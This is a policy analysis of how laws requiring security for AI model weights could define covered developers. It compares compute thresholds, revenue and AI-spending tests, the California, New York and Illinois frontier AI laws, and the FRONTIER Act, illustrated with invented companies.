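- test its own defences regularly, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness it finds and whether it has fixed them
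- report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days

The framework calls for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and doesn't require SL4 or any other specific security level. On a natural reading, a company whose model has little dangerous capability could comply with good ordinary security, while a company with one of the best models would need far more. This makes a low compute line easier to defend, because the developer of a harmless model above the line would face paperwork and some testing rather than having to construct a new building. The drawback is that a small firm can't look up what "scaled" means for its own model and may pay lawyers and consultants to find out.

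### The number of firms and the cost to each

Sacks objects that the law would cover many firms and that each would bear a heavy cost. The cost per firm affects the total much more than the number of firms does. The rough range of 40 to 120 developers above 10^25 by the end of 2028 changes the total by a factor of 3, while the invented costs used earlier, $1 million for a report and $1 billion for SL4, change it by a factor of 1,000.

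| Duty | 40 developers | 120 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | $40 million | $120 million |
| Reach SL4 | $40 billion | $120 billion |

The total cost triples from the low end of the forecast to the high end, but requiring SL4 instead of a report multiplies it by a thousand. A compute threshold of 10^25 on its own looks far too low for an SL4 mandate.

Sacks is right about who can absorb the cost where the cost is fixed. Spread over ten years, the $1 billion for SL4 is $100 million a year, which is 0.5% of A's revenue and about 17% of D's. For a company with $80 million in revenue it is 125%, so the company would have to find new investors, be bought or stop training large models. Some costs are lower for a small company because it has fewer staff to vet and fewer servers to guard. But specially designed chips and isolated networks take much the same engineering work however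 many people use them.

People in this debate are more confident than the evidence about what happens to small firms in practice justifies. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They then rated four approaches to AI security. They rated standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers best on security and worst on the burden to industry. These ratings are informed judgements, and they include no estimate of how many small companies a rule would drive out or what it would cost each of them.

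Government contracting is a partial comparison, because suppliers accept security rules as a condition of the sale. Mitch and colleagues expect that overly strict rules for companies selling AI to federal agencies would deter some developers from taking part. A developer that turns down a government contract loses one customer but can continue the rest of its business. It could avoid a mandate only by keeping its models below the compute line, so experience with contractors may understate the effect of a mandate on small AI companies.

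A government can also lower the cost directly. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers wider access to the state's programmes for vetting staff and to its penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They propose this as part of a voluntary approach, but it would be at least as useful under a mandate. Small firms would benefit most, because they are the least able to hire people who know how foreign intelligence services work.

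## How a dangerous model can fall below the compute line

A fixed compute threshold can cover more developers every year and still miss a dangerous model, because a model's capability depends on more than training compute. C, the invented small company whose model is strong at cyberattacks, used 4×10^24 operations to train it. That is less than half of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the FRONTIER Act's.

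Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos give the most detailed account of the problem in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They examine four ways to get more capability from a given amount of training compute: fine-tuning a model, training it with the help of an existing one, enlarging an existing one, and using more compute each time the model runs. For each, they estimate how much training compute it saves and propose a change to the law. Developers have good commercial reasons to use all four, so a model can end up below the line without anyone trying to avoid the law. General progress in training methods also reduces the compute a model needs, and over several years it probably has the largest effect.

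### Better training methods

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, for example by filtering the training data better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes each innovation by its compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given ability. A developer can also use these innovations to get a better model from the same compute.

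The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The third estimate doesn't directly support the other two, because it is about the operations needed to run a model, not to train one.

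A newer estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is much higher. The paper was published by MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls once somebody has reached it. That is the relevant rate for a security law, which has to account for C matching last year's leaders. The analysis sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest amount of compute that had yet reached each score. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and nearly 60-fold as a weighted average. Allowing for other evidence, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

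Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised serious objections. The rates for individual score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests a fragile method. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. One critic suspected that the result depended heavily on two models with wastefully large training runs, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. Without them, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The same critic still thought threefold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress, and their forecast implied about 13-fold over the following year.

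Even the low figure, a threefold yearly drop in the compute needed for a given ability, is a problem for a law with a fixed line. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in June 2024, around when the EU adopted its threshold, would now take less than 10^24. An ability that takes 10^27 today would take less than 10^25 in a little over four years. If the drop were 20-fold a year, that would happen in about 18 months.

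### Distillation

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling a "student" model from a stronger "teacher" takes up to about ten times less compute, but their evidence varies a lot. In their plotted comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Orca, a small model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of its teacher's. These last two comparisons don't show that the student was as good as its teacher, so tenfold is best read as an upper estimate for a student that matches its teacher.

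A student model can also outperform its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model trained with expert teachers needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch, and eventually outperformed it by 42%.

They propose that a law either cover every student model whose teacher is above the line, or lower the line tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They consider this manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations were known to have trained a model above 10^24. They also warn that the number could rise quickly, since a team of six built Orca.

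Either remedy could bring C under the law. If C's teacher was the large company A's model, at 5×10^26 operations, the teacher rule covers C under any of the thresholds discussed. The lower European line also covers C, but the lower American one doesn't. The same rules would also cover a harmless customer-service model that learned from A's model. The remedies are reasonable for the laws Pistillo and Villalobos had in mind, which require tests and reports. But a run of 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so a duty to reach SL4 would fall on many small firms for no benefit.

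The teacher rule is also hard to apply when someone else owns the teacher. C may not know how much compute A used, and if C copied A's outputs in violation of A's terms, it has a strong reason to hide it. The bill on distillation attacks that Johnson reported on in October would produce federal guidance, but guidance alone would not require whoever holds the student to protect it.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in the EU, and sell only a student model below the line. EU rules don't count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. A security mandate could cover the hidden teacher fairly easily by applying to every model above the line that a company holds, since the teacher's weights are worth stealing whether or not anyone sells access to it. The student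 would still need a separate rule.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used about 10 trillion tokens of model-written text to train the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), then published the training data. The EU's compute count excludes public synthetic data, so another developer can train on this text without counting the compute used to generate it.

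### Building on an existing model

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measured losses vary by about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest reliable sign of a better model. That takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

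times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up. The rule is meant to spare ordinary users of open models. One website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

The derivation rests on a law about pre-training, but developers have since learned to get much more out of the training that follows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, can replace about nine-tenths of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training produce the same performance as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older methods. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data. But the reasoning training in the example costs only 10% as much as the pre-training, so the 15% rule would ignore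 the step that made the saving possible.

The EU counts every operation, but this does little to bring such a model above the compute line. It adds only a tenth to the model's total compute, even though the model's ability improves as much as it would with ten times the compute.

Developers can also enlarge a model by using the weights of a small trained model as part of a bigger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%, though the 76% comes from an image model and the highest figure they cite for a language model is about 60%. For enlarged models, they suggest compute lines of 5×10^25 in the United States and 5×10^24 in the EU, or 2×10^25 and 2×10^24 to allow for the largest saving.

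A law should add up the compute used in both stages, or a developer could cross the line in two steps without being covered. A special line for enlarged models seems unnecessary, because a 60% saving cuts compute by a factor of 2.5, and ordinary progress in training methods achieves that in less than a year even at the slow rate.

### More computing when the model is used

Users can use more compute to run a trained model, which is called inference, by letting it reason for longer or by collecting many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

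They propose converting the extra inference into training compute. Take a model trained with 10^24 operations, which would normally use about 10^11 for each request. If its developer raises this to 10^14, a thousandfold increase, the law would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train. (Their own example goes up to 10^15 but mistakenly calls this a thousandfold increase.) They admit that the rule would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where hundreds of much smaller models could qualify. They also think few developers would stay below a line this way, because it makes every request more expensive.

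No existing threshold takes inference into account. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found this gap when comparing the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI. Ansari considers it plainly false that training compute determines what the best systems can do, but would keep the thresholds as a first screen.

The conversion rule has a further problem under a security mandate, because after a theft the thief decides how much inference to use. The expense that deters a company with millions of customers matters far less to an attacker who needs one success. At RAND's price of under half a cent per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer would cost less than five dollars even with a thousand times the usual computing. Hacking may also benefit more than most uses from extra inference, since an attacker can try many versions of an attack and see at once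 which one works.

A mandate would therefore have to assume that a thief will use a lot of inference compute, regardless of how much the developer uses. Every model above 10^24 would then count as a model above 10^26, so the conversion would amount to a much lower threshold.

Rules on inference can't substitute for protecting the weights either. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found none adequate when a capable state runs the model itself.

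### Narrow models

A general compute line also misses models with a narrow purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, lists as one weakness of compute thresholds that models working with different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute.

Biological models are the main example in law, because Biden's order gave them a separate line at 10^23 operations. A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion letters of genetic sequence at one token each, would take 1.2×10^23 operations by the usual formula. That is just above the biological line and more than 800 times below the general one. At the same 2024 prices, the run would cost about $84,000, which a university department could afford.

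A law that required SL4 for such a model would mostly stop people from building it. Some biological models may deserve that treatment, but the compute figure doesn't help identify which ones. The line at 10^23 was close to a guess, given the lack of research that Heim and Koessler noted.

The separate biological threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it could miss models trained on a mix of data. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations, a fifth of them on biological sequences, would have been below the general threshold and exempt from the biological one, even though its biological training alone used 100 times the biological threshold. A new law could close this gap by counting the operations spent on biological data separately.

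Biden's order had no separate compute line for cyberattack, C's speciality, and it is hard to see how to write one. Training data for hacking is largely ordinary code and text about computers, which nearly every language model learns from.

### Real models below 10^25 and 10^26

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided the best-known cases. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, its V3 model of December 2024 was the best open pre-trained model of its time, with a tenth of the compute of the next best, Llama 3. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3×10^24 operations. R1 followed a month later and matched OpenAI's o1. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that every DeepSeek model between V3 and V4, including R1, used V3's design.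 Kimi K2, a 2025 model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, also took about 3×10^24 operations to train, based on the figures in *Kimi K2* (2025).

DeepSeek's next generation is a lesson in how much can depend on the counting rules. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger version, V4-Pro:

6 × (4.9×10^10) × (3.3×10^13) = 9.7×10^24

That is 3% short of the EU's threshold, before later training. DeepSeek then trained a set of specialist models and combined them into one, so V4-Pro may well be above 10^25 by the EU's count. The smaller V4-Flash comes to 2.5×10^24, and DeepSeek says it performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks.

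*K2-Horizon* shows that a university can now do similar work. Its largest model has 23.6 billion active parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which took about 2.4×10^24 operations. In the K2 Team's tests, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a benchmark of software tool use and came close to GPT-5.6 Luna. It was weaker at expert-level science.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an example of a capable model that appears to fall below the 10^26 line. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives it 104 billion active parameters. If it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, its training took about 2×10^25 operations. It would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Yet *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it very near the frontier at its release, second only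 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work.

| Model | Date | Training compute | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About 3×10^24 | OpenAI's o1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | About 2.5×10^24 | GPT-5.2, on reasoning |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | About 10^25 | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Perhaps 2×10^25 | The best closed models, on some tests |
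| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | About 2.4×10^24 | GPT-5.6 Terra, on using tools |

The compute figures are mostly rough estimates from the formula. They leave out reinforcement learning and anything a teacher model contributed, and the token count for Kimi K3 is an assumption. The comparisons are even less reliable because developers choose which benchmarks to publish. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own tests on V4-Pro, some with unpublished questions. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

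The gap was widest in some of the areas that matter most for security. V4-Pro solved 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, a figure that is partly a statistical estimate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On a set of science questions, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

### Last year's danger

A defender of compute lines can accept all of these cases and still argue that the most dangerous model at any moment should be among those that used the most compute. The largest developers can use better methods too, and they apply them to far more compute. A model below the line can then only do what the leaders' models could do some time ago.

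How long ago depends on two rates. Let *F* be the largest training run, *T* the threshold, *g* the yearly growth of the largest run and *r* the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given ability. An ability that the leaders reached *L* years ago took *F*/*g*^*L* operations then, and takes *F*/(*g* × *r*)^*L* now. The best model below the line is the one for which this equals *T*, so

*L* = log(*F*/*T*) / log(*g* × *r*)

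With the largest run at 10^27 and fourfold growth a year, the lags are as follows.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag of the best model below 10^25 | Lag of the best model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months | 11 months |
| 20-fold | 13 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 5 months |

"Last year's danger" thus fairly describes what a line at 10^25 misses. CAISI puts the lag for V4-Pro, which is right at that line, at eight months, a little shorter than any of these estimates. At 10^26 the lag is about half a year, and judging by Kimi K3, it can be even shorter on some tasks. Raising the line to spare small developers, as Sacks would like, also lets models with more recent abilities fall below it.

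The calculation assumes that the largest run produces the best model, which has not always been true. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks. GPT-4.5 was disappointing, and Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

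This is a bigger problem for the relative line that Kumar and Manning suggested, set at a tenth of the largest run, because one huge but mediocre model could lift that line above the best model. With a fixed line, it matters only if the better model is also below the line. Epoch AI expected the exception to be temporary, since reasoning training would itself soon take up a large share of the compute. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year.

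Even when the reply is right about the order of the models, a model that was dangerous last year may still be dangerous. As with the relative line, that depends partly on who steals it, since a year-old model is more useful to a criminal group than to a state with good developers of its own. It also depends on the type of harm. Software companies can fix the flaws that last year's models could find, so some of the danger from an old hacking model fades, but help with making a pathogen stays useful until there is a defence against it.

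Suppose C's model is a cheap general one, a year behind the leaders in everything, including hacking, and anyone can download an equally capable model. A thief would gain nothing by stealing it, so a compute line correctly excludes C. But if C distilled a leading model and put most of its effort into cyberattack, its model could match the best at breaking into computers while still falling below the line and being a year behind in chemistry and law. A thief could then get leading hacking capabilities from a company with $80 million in revenue and ordinary security.

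None of the real models above is a clear example of the specialised C. They are all general models, and V4-Pro was much further behind at hacking than at science. A model like C is plausible because the means to build one exist, but the evidence so far fits the defender's reply better, at least for cyberattacks and a compute line at 10^25.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds should not be used alone and work best as an easy-to-apply first filter, and Ansari agrees. A first filter handles over-coverage well, because the regulator can examine the retailer E more closely and then exempt it. But it misses C, because the regulator doesn't examine models below the line. A law that starts from compute would need another way to cover C, based on evidence of what C's model can do.

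## Revenue and spending as the test

A developer test bases coverage on facts about the company, usually its revenue or its spending on AI. Laws use company size in three ways, and an argument for one often fails for the others.

A law could use company size as its only test. If it covered every company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it would include the large AI company A, the open-weight developer D and the retailer E. It would miss the start-up B, which has a powerful model but no revenue, and the small company C, whose model is strong at carrying out cyberattacks.

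A law can also cover only companies that meet both a compute threshold and a size test, as in Anthropic's framework. Adding the size test can only exclude companies, so it can't bring in C.

A law can also scale its duties to a developer's size, with light duties for every developer above a compute threshold and heavier ones for the largest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". For security, the most important choice in such a law is the tier at which the duty to protect model weights begins.

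### The argument for covering companies by AI spending

The fullest case for a developer test comes from Dean Ball, who soon afterwards joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording for a statute. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI models, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They treat the figure as an illustration. Their argument has five premises:

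1. Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, and probably used far less than 10^26 operations.
2. Nobody has a better test of models ready. A test that named dangerous abilities directly would need agreement on what those are and how to measure them.
3. Much of the risk comes from the company as a whole and not from any single model.
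4. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, so a legislature would have to revise a spending line less often. Legislators and officials without technical training can also follow such changes more easily.
5. A high spending line spares small companies. It also lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

The paper compares AI with finance and medicines. American law regulates many financial companies at the level of the firm, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so the law can regulate drugs one at a time. Model weights are more like the bank's product, because one careless hire can put them in the hands of a foreign intelligence service even if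 the file itself never changes.

Spending thresholds need less revision than compute thresholds, but they still need some. A company that spends $250 million a year on AI and doubles its budget annually will reach $1 billion in two years, whether or not its models have caught up with the leaders. A compute threshold covers more companies over time because budgets grow and computing gets cheaper, and only budget growth affects a threshold set in dollars.

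### Secrets, staff and unreleased models

The premise about company-wide risks matters most for a security mandate. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own without accessing the developer's weights. In another, a developer fails to vet its employees, and one of them sabotages the systems the developer relies on for safety. A rule about how a company handles particular models would not address either problem.

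Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a developer's best model is a very capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biology, while an older, weaker model has that knowledge. Someone who stole both could combine them. A mandate that protected only the best model would leave the older one as the easier target. A system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel could likewise be more dangerous than any one of them, even though none crosses a compute threshold.

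These arguments are a good reason to make the duties company-wide, but a much weaker reason to select companies by their spending. A law could cover any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations and require it to vet all its staff and guard all its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this design as a sensible intermediate step. The case for a spending test therefore has to rest mostly on the weaknesses of compute thresholds and the wish to spare small firms.

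A spending test does have the advantage of covering a company that has valuable secrets but no very large model. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion in a year, discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute, and matches the leading models with a run of 2×10^25 operations. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover it, but the sample wording would. Because that wording includes planned spending, the duty can also begin before a training run does. But this gives at most about a year's notice, and SL5 facilities take several years to build.

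The test also doesn't determine which of the company's models need protection. For reporting rules, Ball and Ramakrishnan would let each developer decide where one of its models ends and the next begins, as long as its published documents cover all of them. That is reasonable for a duty to publish documents, but if the developer had to meet SL4, it would have a strong financial reason to draw the boundaries so that very few files had to be kept in the expensive building.

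### Why company size misses C

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote California's expert report, had concluded the opposite a month earlier, that generic developer-level thresholds seem undesirable. E, for example, earns $50 billion a year from shops, but that revenue is no measure of how much its customer-service model could help a thief.

AI spending is a less generic measure, and it handles E much better. E spent $300 million on AI in three years, far below the threshold of $1 billion in one year. But C spent only $150 million over the same three years, so any spending threshold low enough to cover C would also cover E. The same is true of training compute and revenue. All three measure size, so they rank E, which is harmless, above C, which is dangerous.

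Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness. They write that a test based on company size may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer for that case. A separate company-based rule might work while a manageable number of firms have dangerous models. If the number grew beyond that, governments might have to restrict who may possess such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work, or spend heavily on making vital infrastructure harder to attack.

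They worry less about evasion. A developer could divide its research budget among several legal entities so that none reached $1 billion. But American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in labour law and banking supervision, and with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice. This seems right for a group the size of A, but the argument is weaker for developers near the threshold, where the regulator would have to look at many more companies and the sums in dispute would be smaller.

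### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted laws for frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines them together. All three apply a compute test first, then use revenue to determine how extensive a developer's duties are.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definitions in the other two laws are largely the same, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares all three laws with a federal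 draft.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for large developers | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
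| Large developers file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

The duty to protect weights begins at the large tier. In California, a large developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The frameworks in New York and Illinois closely follow this model, and Illinois adds an independent audit. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but none of the three laws sets a required security level such as SL3 or SL4, so a company could comply by following a framework that promises little.

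The reporting rules have a gap that would be serious in a security mandate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In SB 53, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for later use, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

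California's legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while drafting the bill. The change exempted developers with revenue between those amounts from publishing a framework, which is a modest loss of coverage for a law about documents. It didn't affect B, which earns nothing and would have been outside the large tier at either threshold.

A threshold based on total revenue can also, oddly, cover a big company because of its sales in other industries. If E trained a single model with 2×10^26 operations, it would immediately become a large frontier developer in all three states because of its clothing and grocery sales. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI.

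### From revenue to spending in Congress

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a revenue test too. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, published in June 2026, covered topics ranging from frontier models to layoffs. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, a frontier developer would count as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights and hire a licensed outside verifier to check it. Under the draft, Congress's audit office would also report on whether existing protections for weights are sufficient.

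Unlike the state laws, the draft set a revenue floor even for the lowest tier. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a company with $50 million or less in gross revenue would not count as a frontier developer, however large its model. In a question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) described the draft as exempting open-source developers, start-ups and organisations with fewer resources from transparency reporting. The size tests don't consistently exempt these groups. D is an open-weight developer, but it would count as large because it has $600 million in revenue and a model above 10^26.

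*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader bill. The Act removes the revenue floor from the lowest tier and uses AI spending alongside revenue in the two higher tiers. The table gives the definitions and security-related duties in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties that bear on security |
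|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of nonpublic weights; have an outside auditor check compliance every year; report on risks from internal use |
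| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Let a licensed verifier judge whether the protections are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The revenue figures are totals for three years, so a developer can enter the large tier with average revenue of about $17 million a year, a small fraction of the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Spending is now the harder condition to meet.

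Two more invented companies, both with models trained with more than 10^26 operations, show the effect. The first earns $300 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years. It counts as large under the bill but would not have under the draft. The second earns $600 million a year, mostly from outside AI, and has spent $400 million on AI in three years. It would have counted as large under the draft but drops to the lowest tier under the bill. This is an improvement for a security law, since the company that spends more on AI is more likely to have a model worth stealing.

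Reporting requirements also improved. Under the FRONTIER Act, theft of weights is a critical safety incident even if no one has been hurt, and even developers in the lowest tier have to report it. The draft had already dropped the condition of actual harm, but it gave developers 15 days to report.

The bill's requirement for security itself is still mostly a document. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights. Those requirements could in principle become a real security standard, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. If the Under Secretary did require SL4, every developer that meets the present definition of "large" would have to build it.

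The definition of AI spending could also discourage security, because it counts money spent on security along with development, training, fine-tuning, modification and evaluation. A developer that has spent $950 million in three years would enter the large tier by spending another $60 million on guarding its weights. Congress could easily fix this by leaving security out of the total.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill, with new language on containing models.

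By early December, Trahan had a revised version, and Obernolte had not formally signed on to it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revision would leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July text would have displaced much of what the three states require. If Congress leaves those state laws in force but keeps the July tiers, a developer could be large under federal law but not under state law, or the reverse. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

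### How B stays out of the large tier

The table applies each rule to the five invented developers.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million a year, with no other test | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI spending above $1 billion in one year | Covered | Depends on the year | Not covered | Depends on the year | Not covered |
| State laws | Large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Large | Not covered |
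| Great American AI Act draft | Large | Not covered | Not covered | Large | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Very large | Lowest tier | Not covered | Large | Not covered |

The answer "depends on the year" because spending is counted by calendar year. B spent $1.5 billion over three years, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover it only if more than $1 billion of that fell in a single calendar year. The same condition applies to D, which spent $1.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window handles this better, because a developer can't avoid the threshold by spreading a training programme across calendar years.

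B spends well over the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold and stays out of the large tier only because the bill also requires revenue, which B doesn't have. B would have to tell the government within 72 hours of learning that someone had stolen its weights. It would not have to publish a plan for preventing such a theft, follow it, or let anyone audit it. D, whose model took the same amount of compute, would have to do all three.

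B would remain exempt for months after it began selling its model. If it earned $5 million a month, its revenue would reach exactly $50 million after ten months. The bill requires more than that, so B would cross the threshold in the eleventh month. Under the bill, the figures are assessed on the first day of each month, and the developer then has 90 days to publish a framework. B's first framework would be due about 14 months after launch, and the weights would have existed for even longer.

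Money from investors doesn't normally count as revenue, so a start-up can raise billions and still be classified as small. This makes some sense for a rule meant to protect companies that can't afford to comply, but a company that has found $1.5 billion for AI can afford to write a security plan. Dropping the revenue condition from the large tier would bring B into that tier without changing how the other four are classified. It would add only companies that have trained a model above 10^26 and spent $1 billion while earning almost nothing, and there can't be many of them.

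The case is harder if the duty is SL4. At the invented price of $1 billion, SL4 would cost B two-thirds of what it has spent on AI in three years. B might have to delay its next model or sell itself to a larger company. Either would hurt B, but B's weights would do as much damage in the wrong hands as D's, regardless of the companies' revenue.

The 36-month window can also release a developer too early. If $300 million of D's $1.2 billion in spending came from a training run at the start of the period, D's total would fall to $900 million once that run was more than three years old, unless new spending replaced it. D would then leave the large tier even if it still held unpublished weights from later runs. A mandate should keep the duty in place for as long as the developer holds unpublished weights that are still dangerous.

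### Companies in groups

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine a developer's figures with those of its affiliates, the companies linked to it by control. Otherwise, A could avoid being classed as large by moving its research into one subsidiary and its sales into another. The rule also means that B would become large if E's owners bought B, because E's revenue would count as B's.

California counts companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or that another controls, "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent that owns a developer directly might not be an affiliate. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the rule, but a developer with a billion dollars at stake would have good reason to argue for it. Adding "directly or" before "through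 an intermediary" would remove the ambiguity.

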